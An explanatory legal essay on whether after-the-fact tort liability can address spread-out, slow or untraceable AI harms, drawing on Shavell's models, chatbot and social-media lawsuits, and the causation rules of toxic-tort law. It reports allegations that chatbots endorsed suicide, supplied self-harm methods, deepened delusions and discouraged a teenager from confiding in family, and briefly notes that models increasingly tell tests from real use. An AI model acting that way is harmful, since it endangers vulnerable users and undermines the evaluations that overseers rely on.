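# Can liability after the fact deal with AI harms that are spread out, slow to appear or hard to trace?

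## What is harm-triggered liability, and which AI harms strain it?

Harm-triggered liability is a legal duty to pay that arises only after an injury has happened and the injured person has proved who caused it. Lawyers also call it ex post liability, from the Latin for "after the fact". The alternative is ex ante regulation, which requires a company to test a product, obtain a licence or report a danger before anyone is harmed. Most legal systems use both. For example, a car maker must meet crash standards before it sells a car, and must pay if a faulty brake later injures a driver.

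Liability is currently the main legal control on artificial intelligence in the United States. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called the advance regulation of the most capable AI models "anemic" and concluded that tort law will largely govern them until this changes. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money damages.

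Tort law copes well with a road crash, where the injury is sudden and everyone can see who hit whom. But many of the harms that people fear from AI may appear years later, have several causes, come from a system that nobody can identify, or be spread so widely that no single person notices a loss. Some of the obstacles to suing over such harms are rules, such as filing deadlines, that a court or legislature could change. Others exist because liability applies only once harm can be proved, and changing those rules would not remove them.

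### What a claimant has to prove

American tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The most common tort claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, lists four elements that a claimant must ordinarily prove: duty, breach, injury and causation.

Suppose a driver looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian, breaking the pedestrian's leg. Drivers have a duty to take reasonable care toward pedestrians, and looking at the phone breached it. Courts readily award money for an injury like a broken leg, but they have been less willing to hear negligence claims from people who lost only revenue. Causation has two parts. Under the but-for test, the court asks whether the pedestrian would have escaped injury if the driver had watched the road. The court then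 decides whether the link between breach and injury is direct enough to justify holding the driver responsible, which lawyers call proximate cause. Drivers are typically responsible for results that a person could reasonably anticipate, not for remote ones.

In England and the United States, the claimant must prove that each element is more likely true than not. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities. American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence, or its "greater weight", in the words of a negligence text on Open Casebook, a free library of law-school materials. German civil courts set a higher standard, under which the judge must be firmly convinced that the fact is true. A pedestrian with a witness can meet either standard. Under the ordinary rule, a claimant who proves duty, breach and injury but can show only a 40 per cent probability of causation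 receives nothing, rather than 40 per cent of the loss.

### Negligence, strict liability, products and nuisance

The best-known test for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away and sank with its cargo. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, now called the Hand formula, a person who omits a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose that a safety filter would cost an AI company $1 million a year and would remove a 4 per cent yearly chance of a $50 million loss. P times L is $2 million, so the company is negligent if it leaves the filter out.

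Law teachers are somewhat cautious about the formula. Students who read the case on Open Casebook have to consider whether a jury should ever see the formula, and whether its three variables capture everything that makes conduct unreasonable. With a new AI system, a simpler problem is that nobody has a good estimate of P, the probability of harm.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Courts reserve this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, as Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) thought it conceivable that building the most powerful AI models could count as such an activity. They added that courts hesitate to lengthen the list and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable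 for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's control.

In Shavell's basic model, negligence and strict liability both lead a company to take the right amount of care, provided that courts measure care and harm correctly. But under negligence, a company that has taken due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to limit the scale of its activity. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. This difference matters more when more harm remains after reasonable precautions. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, that harm could be large even if each conversation carries very little risk.

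Product liability covers injuries from defective products. The claimant must show that the product was defective when a commercial seller sold it and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. Lawyers often call this liability strict, but Van der Merwe and colleagues consider it a mixture, with some standards close to negligence and large differences between states. The claim also requires a product, and in 2024 they found that American courts had most often refused to treat software as one unless it came inside a physical object. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. American judges now face the question of whether software is a product in the first lawsuits over chatbots.

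Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road or river. Governments usually bring the claim, and they may seek money as well as a court order to stop the interference or repair its effects. Because the claim rests on a shared right rather than one person's injury, it is an obvious candidate for harms with no individual victim.

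### What liability is for

Liability is mainly meant to compensate people who have suffered harm and to deter others from causing more. Courts can also punish especially bad conduct with extra, "punitive" damages. In an ordinary accident, one payment both compensates and deters. When harm is slow to appear or thinly spread, one can happen without the other. A fund might compensate victims without making anyone more careful, or a company might take more care because it fears a lawsuit that no victim ever brings.

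Shavell gives deterrence priority over compensation because insurance can pay victims far more cheaply. By the estimates he cites, the liability system costs a dollar or more in lawyers, courts and lost time for every dollar that reaches a victim. He concludes that if society had no need to create incentives for safety, it would do best to drop liability and leave compensation to insurers. Someone who thinks that wrongdoers should answer to their victims will find this too narrow, but it sets a demanding test for slow AI harms. The prospect of a claim that may arrive in ten years must change how a company behaves today.

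### Shavell's four factors

The standard framework for choosing between lawsuits and advance rules comes from *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984). Shavell compared liability with regulation on four points: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

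Liability tends to have an advantage over regulation when it comes to knowledge, because a company usually understands its own activity better than a regulator does. If it expects to pay for harm, it can act on that understanding without waiting for instructions. Victims also normally notice that something has injured them. AI developers surely know more about their systems than any agency. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose novel dangers, since a record of what a company knew can help a claimant. He therefore calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and doubts that any change in the liability rules could adequately fix this.

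Ability to pay and escape from suit both favour regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put them into a formula. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. Society wants to keep the total of x + p(x)h as low as possible. The company has assets y and faces a probability q that anyone will sue it successfully, so it minimises something else:

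x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, because a court cannot collect more than the company owns. Suppose the harm would be $200 million, the company owns $50 million, and one victim in five would sue. The company then expects to pay $10 million per accident, so it takes the care appropriate to a $10 million harm, a twentieth of the true figure. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the award judgment-proof. Shavell observed that even a large firm's potential for harm is often great in relation to its assets, so a large firm may be judgment-proof too.

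Shavell's examples of injurers escaping suit were health and environmental risks, where harm may be hard to trace to its source or may fall on many people at once. AI can also hide the source of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. In theory, a court can correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only one injurer in five pays, that one should pay five times the harm. In the example above, that would mean an award of $1 billion against a company that owns $50 million. Raising damages therefore makes up for a low chance of suit (q) only when the injurer's assets (y) are high.

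Administrative cost is less one-sided. Liability costs nothing until harm occurs, whereas a regulator must inspect the safe and the dangerous alike. But the cost of suing can also keep liability from deterring harm. In Shavell's example, a harm is certain unless the injurer spends one hundredth of its value on prevention. If each victim's loss is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues, so the injurer has no financial reason to prevent the harm.

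Regulation is not better in general, because in the model the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is and sets one standard to suit the average risk. That standard is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones. Regulation does better than liability when q or y is low enough, or when the companies are similarly dangerous. Shavell's reading of existing practice in the 1984 article was that ordinary torts belong mainly to liability, while serious hazards to health and the environment need direct control. The argument is theoretical and does not measure how low q is for any real industry.

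### Three hypothetical cases

A student begins to confide in a chatbot at nineteen and talks to it most evenings for six years. She sees less of her friends and sleeps badly, and at twenty-five she is diagnosed with severe depression. During those years she also loses a parent, changes jobs twice and tries two other companies' chatbots.

Delay is the most visible obstacle in her case. She must sue within a limitation period, which often runs from the discovery of the injury, and it is not obvious when she discovered a gradual decline. A repose period, a final cut-off that runs from the sale or act, may expire before she falls ill. By the time she sues, the company may have deleted the chats, retired the model and run out of money. Van der Merwe and colleagues also mention gaps of several years, and even decades, between filing and final judgment. Even if all four elements are present, the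 claim can fail because of a deadline or a lost record, or succeed against a company that can no longer pay.

The many causes of her illness are a separate problem, which affects only causation. She has to show that she would probably have stayed well without this chatbot, even though she had also been through bereavement and other upheavals. Judges could relax this requirement, but Shavell points out that a polluter strictly liable for every cancer in its district, including those with other causes, might have to give up worthwhile production. He thinks the requirement matters less under negligence, where overpaying only gives a careless firm more reason to be careful.

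In a hypothetical case, a hospital loses $40 million when attackers shut down its computers. Investigators find that the attackers used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The attackers ran it on their own machines and left no record of which model it was. Four developers had published models that could have been used in the attack.

The hospital's injury and the AI model's part in it are clear, but the hospital does not know whom to sue. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) separates two kinds of doubt: whether a party or natural "background" factors caused the harm, and which of several parties caused it. The student faces mainly the first kind, and the hospital faces the second. Even if the hospital could identify the developer, it would still have to address whether the criminals' misuse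 of the model broke the chain of causation between the developer and the damage. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to treat misuse by a third party as breaking that chain only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They expect public warnings from AI experts and companies to make such misuse look foreseeable, though courts in different states may disagree, as they have over gun makers.

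In the last case, 50 million people use AI assistants that slightly favour a proposed law when they answer questions about it. This raises support for the law among these users from 50 to 51 per cent, a net gain of half a million supporters. Nobody, including the users themselves, can tell who would not have supported the law otherwise.

A statistician might prove causation here beyond serious doubt, but the other elements of a tort claim would be harder to establish. Tort law does not ordinarily recognise a changed opinion as an injury. The general duty of care protects people's bodies and property, with narrower duties for reputation and emotional harm, and it is hard to find in it a duty to leave public opinion undisturbed. Claimants may also lack the right to sue, since American federal courts hear only those who have suffered a concrete injury of their own. Van der Merwe and colleagues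 give election interference and damage to the information environment as examples of harms the tort system is poorly equipped to handle. Partly for this reason, they conclude that "even a perfectly calibrated tort liability regime will significantly under-deter" harmful conduct. They expect legislation to ease some of the limits they describe and others to persist.

### How uncertain the harms are

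These cases assume that the harm is real, but in practice that is often disputed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence and drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Some of these risks have already caused documented harms, while others are more uncertain but could be severe.

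The evidence is uneven even where harm is well established. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or serious it is. Evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks has grown, partly through AI companies' own security analyses. They also report that AI-generated content can influence people as much as human-written content in experiments, but this does not show that any population has changed its mind. Testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

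They call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A court in a damages case has no such choice, because it cannot award anything until someone has proved that an injury occurred. The threat of liability can still prevent harm earlier, because a company that expects to pay damages in ten years has reason to take precautions now, whether or not a regulator is sure of the danger. But that incentive depends on q, the company's chance of facing a successful claim, and weak evidence about a harm lowers that chance.

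## What have the first lawsuits over chatbots and social media shown?

Most early American lawsuits over AI injuries each concern one person who died or fell ill after talking to a chatbot. Suits over social media, where algorithms choose what each user sees next, began earlier and have gone further. One reached a jury in March 2026 and involved a much longer exposure than the typical chatbot case.

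### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, about ten months after he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She claimed the company had designed its characters to seem human and offered them to children without adequate safeguards.

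The defendants asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then provide a remedy. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. The company also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to accept at that stage that the output was speech.

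In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury heard evidence on whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. Families in several other states settled at about the same time. The parties did not disclose the terms. Later claimants can cite the 2025 ruling to argue that a chatbot can be a product, although one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

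### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had given him information about methods of suicide. They also alleged that OpenAI's own software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one had stepped in, and that the company had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o, the model he used. Their claims include negligence and strict product liability. For the strict liability claim, they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

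In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that Raine had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had broken its terms of use and that its testing of the model was reasonable. The earlier risk factors bear on causation, because he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. Reasonable testing bears on breach, so it could defeat the negligence claim without defeating the strict liability claim.

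The Raine case is now one of many. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) assigns the preparation of such cases to one judge, but the claims remain separate, and each claimant must still prove what happened to one person.

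One of the twelve involves a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports her estate's claim that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge allowed that case to continue.

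Later suits cover a wider range of injuries. In July 2026, a Florida pastor claimed that ChatGPT's medical advice had led him to delay treatment until he suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The same month, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot had deepened his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, claiming that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

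Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that four more people or families sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October. The advocacy group behind the suits, Tech Justice Law, had already helped to file about a dozen cases and expected these to join the coordinated proceeding. One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026) says in its press release that he had talked with ChatGPT over three months and had no history of mental illness, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Two other claimants, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that several months of conversation left them with psychosis. No court has tested the claimants' accounts, and no jury is yet known to have decided a chatbot injury case.

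### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

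This defence concerns duty and foreseeability, so a judge could accept it without examining what the chatbot's answers contributed to the shooting. The widow replied in October that constitutional free speech protection does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor had separately sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). No ruling on OpenAI's motion has been reported.

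If the motion fails, other victims of users' crimes will have a precedent to cite. Unlike the widow, however, the hospital in the earlier hypothetical would still not know which company to sue, because the open-weight model used to attack it was unidentified.

### Why these injuries could reach a court

The chatbot cases are tragic, but in several respects they are easy for tort law. A particular person has died or become seriously ill, and the family knows which product that person used. The company usually holds a dated transcript. The injury also tends to follow within months. Setzer used Character.AI for about ten months before his death, Raine used ChatGPT for about seven, and Habib's conversations covered three.

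The transcripts matter most, because few consumer products keep a word-for-word record of their exchanges with the person they allegedly injured. In the case of Zane Shamblin, another of the coordinated suits, the record extends to the morning of his death, when he wrote that it was time to end his life and the chatbot replied with an approving farewell. A jury can read that exchange and judge what effect it had. Courts can also obtain such records quickly. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had stalked her with ChatGPT's help. A judge gave the company about a week to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

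Defendants can use transcripts too. OpenAI drew on Raine's own chats for both the signs of earlier illness and the count of more than 100 referrals to help. A short interval between chatbot use and harm doesn't settle causation either, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. But it leaves fewer other events to consider. A family and its doctors can reconstruct most of what happened to a teenager over seven months, but would have much more trouble doing so over ten years.

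### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., a Californian whom the court identified by her initials, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), though Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) puts her first use of Instagram at eleven. She sued in July 2023, when she was about 17. *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the features she blamed: endless scrolling, constant notifications, videos that play automatically, algorithmic recommendations and filters that alter a user's face. She alleged that compulsive use had led to anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, an obsession with imagined flaws in one's appearance.

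She first used YouTube eleven years before the lawsuit, and her problems had many other possible causes. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home. Meta, which owns Instagram, told the jury that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. Google's YouTube used its own data to argue that she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for an average of about a minute a day. She had also sued the makers of TikTok and Snapchat, so four companies' products might have contributed.

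Her lawyers also had to work around Section 230, a provision that Congress passed in 1996 and that usually stops people from suing a website or app over material its users have posted. They therefore had to blame the design of the apps rather than the posts and videos she saw, and the jurors were told repeatedly not to consider content. In practice the two are hard to separate, because people scroll through a feed to see its content. Section 230 is a less obvious defence for chatbot companies, because a chatbot's sentences come from the company's own model rather than another user, but courts have yet to settle the point.

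All four companies asked the court to end the case before trial. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused. Google had called the causation issues "undeniably complex", and Kuhl agreed but said a jury had to resolve them. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that K.G.M. had been unwell before she opened its app. Kuhl replied that TikTok might still have added to the harm, and that this too was a question of fact for a jury. She let the claim against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, proceed because K.G.M. had used the app and an expert believed its features could cause illnesses like hers.

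This is a fairly low bar for reaching a jury. The evidence that a warning would have made a difference was also thin. K.G.M. relied on her mother, who testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known of the dangers. That may well be true, but nobody can check what a parent would have done years earlier.

### What the jury decided

TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as defendants. On 25 March 2026, after deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days, the jury found against both.

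The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) shows that jurors found Meta negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram". They also found that Meta had failed to warn adequately of a danger it knew or should have known about, and that each breach was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Their answers in the *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) were the same. Some reports give the impression that the companies lost only for failing to warn. *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026), for example, mentions no other breach.

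The outcome depended largely on the term "substantial factor". In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. A lawyer's analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026) points out that people easily overlook this last part. The jurors could believe everything Meta said about K.G.M.'s home life and still find against it if they thought Instagram had made her condition materially worse.

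The jurors awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation. They also found, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was 30 per cent, or $1.8 million (Claims Journal, 2026).

Jurors had to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility between Meta and YouTube on the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, which had no line for her family, TikTok or Snap. These percentages therefore don't measure how much of her illness came from social media. Jurors may have allowed for other causes when they chose the figure of $3 million, but the form doesn't record whether they did.

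The verdict also does not identify which feature caused the harm. The question about "design or operation" covers automatic playback, notifications and everything else the plaintiff's lawyers criticised, so a company trying to avoid a similar verdict could not tell from this one which feature to remove. Because the jury decided negligence claims, the verdict also leaves open whether a social media app is legally a product.

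### The appeals

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta argued that the trial evidence had repeatedly tied K.G.M.'s problems to what she watched, and so to content that Section 230 protects. On 9 June 2026 Kuhl refused, finding "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She also upheld the punitive damages. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes her finding that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of its young users in its press release *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026).

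Meta gave notice of appeal in July and maintained that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google followed within a week, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

The appeals may reveal little about causation, whichever way they go. If the higher court decides that Section 230 bars the claim, K.G.M. will lose for a reason unrelated to what made her ill. If it upholds the verdict, it will probably say only that a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, and another jury could still find for the companies on similar evidence about another teenager.

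### The settlements

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, one of a few that courts try first so that both sides can judge what the rest are worth. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial*, counts more than 3,000 cases in the California proceeding and more than 3,000 in a parallel federal one.

The next bellwether cases ended without a verdict. In July 2026 TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the next claimant, who then dropped her case against Meta. The cases of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., were due to be tried together in November. They blamed social media for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled with them first, followed by Meta in late October. On 2 November, partway through jury selection, Snap agreed to settle too, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026).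 The terms of all four settlements are secret.

Gregory Dickinson, one of the law professors Bansal interviewed, thought that the companies had decent defences, especially on causation, and were settling even winnable cases because juries disliked them and a single award might be huge. The payments therefore do not necessarily show that the companies expected to lose. Eric Goldman, another professor she interviewed, pointed out that bellwether cases are a kind of statistical sample, and that cases which drop out of the sample provide no data.

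If all 3,000 California claimants received what K.G.M. was awarded, the total would be $18 billion. If juries rejected nine claims in ten, it would be $1.8 billion. Outsiders can't judge from one verdict which figure is closer, and secret settlements don't help. The settlements may still deter the companies that pay them, since those companies know the amounts, but other AI developers don't have that information when they decide how much to spend on protecting young users.

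### Which injuries never become lawsuits

K.G.M.'s case is encouraging for at least one of the earlier hypothetical claimants, the student who becomes severely depressed after six years of confiding in a chatbot. K.G.M. won even though her exposure was long, several companies were involved and her personal life was troubled. But she had advantages the student might lack. She was a child when the exposure began, and her lawyers had internal Meta documents about attracting children, including one, quoted by Michigan Public, on the need to recruit users before their teens to succeed with teenagers. Thousands of other families were also suing over the same apps, which made it worthwhile for lawyers to spend years on the evidence.

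The cases in court are mostly about deaths and grave illnesses, partly because of how American injury lawyers are paid. They usually work for a share of the award, often about a third. That share can justify a long case with expert witnesses when the award is $3 million, but not when it is $20,000, even if the claim is just as sound. Most cases would therefore be about severe harm even if AI also caused a large number of smaller injuries.

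A second filter is that somebody has to suspect the product. K.G.M.'s mother learned of the dangers of social media from a television programme, long after her daughter had begun using the apps. The parents of a teenager who dies may find the chatbot conversations on a phone within days. Someone whose concentration or friendships decline over a decade has no such moment of discovery and may never connect the decline with a chatbot.

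Suppose that chatbots contribute to 1,000 serious injuries, of which 100 are sudden crises and 900 are slow declines. If half the victims of sudden crises sue and nobody else does, the courts will see 50 cases, all with a clear transcript and a short interval between the chats and the injury. If all 50 claimants won in full, the companies would still pay for only 5 per cent of the injuries. Shavell's q, the chance that a victim sues successfully, would be one in two for the sudden harms and zero for the slow ones. The real proportions cannot be worked out from lawsuits alone, because nobody has counted the people who did not sue.

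## How do courts decide what caused an illness with many possible causes?

Depression and psychosis were common long before chatbots. When a user develops one of them, a court has to decide whether the chatbot caused it or whether the user would have become ill anyway, and no scan or blood test can show which. Courts have faced this problem for decades in toxic torts, which are claims over drugs, chemicals and radiation. A few illnesses can usually be traced to one cause. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, for example, is rarely caused by anything but asbestos. But most cancers and nearly all mental illnesses have many possible causes, so much of the evidence has to come from comparing large groups of people.

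Toxic-tort law distinguishes general causation, whether a substance can cause this kind of illness, from specific causation, whether it caused this claimant's illness. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a text for American judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, deals with general causation. In the 1950s, for example, epidemiologists showed that smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer. But a particular smoker with lung cancer might be one of the few who would have developed it without smoking.

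A statistical link does not prove general causation by itself. An earlier edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* says a judge should consider whether the exposure came before the disease, how strong the link is, and whether larger doses bring more disease. The judge should also consider whether other researchers have found the link, whether it makes biological sense, whether something else could explain it, and what happens when the exposure stops.

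### How judges screen the experts

Jurors can't assess this kind of evidence without experts, and in American courts a judge decides which experts they may hear. The leading case concerned Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that American doctors prescribed to roughly 17.5 million women between 1957 and 1982. Two children born with underdeveloped limbs sued its maker, Merrell Dow. Their experts relied on animal tests, on the drug's chemical similarity to other suspect drugs, and on new analyses of other scientists' data.

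The lower courts rejected this evidence because it did not meet the test used at the time, which was general acceptance among scientists. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced that test. A federal judge must now decide whether an expert's method is reliable and whether the testimony is relevant to the point in dispute. The judge can consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, the method's error rate and how widely scientists accept it.

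The Supreme Court then returned the case to the federal appeals court for California. Kozinski (1995), writing for that court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, conceded that judges are "largely untrained in science" and looked for outside signs that the experts' work was sound. He gave most weight to whether they had studied the subject before anyone hired them to testify. None had, and no published study had found that Bendectin caused birth defects. One expert was willing to testify that the drug had injured these two children, but he could not explain how he had ruled out other causes. The rest would say only that it was "capable of causing" such injuries, which is general causation without specific causation. The court excluded all of their testimony, and the families lost without a trial.

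The preference for independent research is sensible, but it favours the makers of new products, because someone who sues a year after a chatbot's release will find few studies that began before the litigation. *Daubert* binds only federal courts. California's state courts, which are hearing most of the suits against OpenAI, have their own rules for screening experts. The K.G.M. jury did not have to estimate how much Instagram raises the risk of depression to find that it was a "substantial factor".

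### Why the risk has to double

Kozinski also expressed "more likely than not" as a number. Limb defects of this kind occur in about one in a thousand births without the drug, so he held that the families had to show a rate of more than two in a thousand among mothers who took it. The relative risk, which is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, therefore had to exceed 2.

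The rule follows from simple arithmetic. Let r₁ be the rate of illness among exposed people and r₀ the rate among otherwise similar unexposed people, so that the relative risk (RR) is r₁/r₀. Among N exposed people, N × r₁ fall ill, and N × r₀ would have fallen ill anyway. The difference is the number of extra cases. If a court knows nothing else about a patient, it can take the extra cases as a share of all cases to be the probability that the exposure caused that patient's illness:

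probability of causation = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk of 2, the calculated probability that the exposure caused an exposed person's illness is exactly 0.5. *Causality and Association* (2007) gives 0.8 for a relative risk of 5. American judges used this calculation well before *Daubert*. In *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, the blog Schachtman Law, which takes the defendants' side, quotes a 1982 ruling that applied it to a nerve disorder in people vaccinated against swine flu.

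Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users would develop an illness in a given year if they didn't use it, but 1,400 do. The relative risk is 1.4 and the probability of causation is 400/1,400, or 29 per cent. None of the 1,400 can show that the chatbot probably caused their illness, so nobody wins, although it injured 400 of them. If 2,200 fall ill instead, the probability rises to 1,200/2,200, or 55 per cent, and all 2,200 win, including the 1,000 who would have been ill anyway.

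The rule is hardest for victims of common illnesses to meet. If the same chatbot added 400 cases of a rare disease to the 100 its users would have had anyway, the relative risk would be 5 and every patient would win. But depression is so common that a product could cause many cases without coming close to doubling the risk. Kozinski acknowledged in a footnote that his rule would leave some injured people without a remedy, but said a looser rule would compensate people whom the drug had not hurt. He left the choice to the states.

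### What the doubling rule leaves out

The formula counts extra cases, but an exposure can cause more cases than that, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in the late 1980s. One reason is that an exposure may hasten an illness that would have happened anyway. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies early, and that person's twin dies later but still within the study. The other pair survive. Each group has one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, even though the exposure shortened one person's life.

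An exposure may also protect some people while harming others. If a chatbot causes depression in 400 users and prevents it in 300 lonely ones, a study will find only 100 extra cases. Both possibilities are realistic for chatbots, since some users say they find comfort in them and others were already becoming ill.

For these reasons, population data give only a range for the probability of causation, as *The Probability of Causation* (2017) explains. The formula gives the bottom of that range, according to *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021). A relative risk above 2 therefore puts the probability above one half, if the study is sound. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking, adds that the claimant must also resemble the people studied. But a relative risk below 2 does not show that the probability is below one half, a point that *From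 Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) credits to Robins and Greenland.

Kozinski made the mistaken inference when he wrote that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation". *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) calls the underlying confusion one of the most common errors experts make and criticizes its spread into precedents and legislation.

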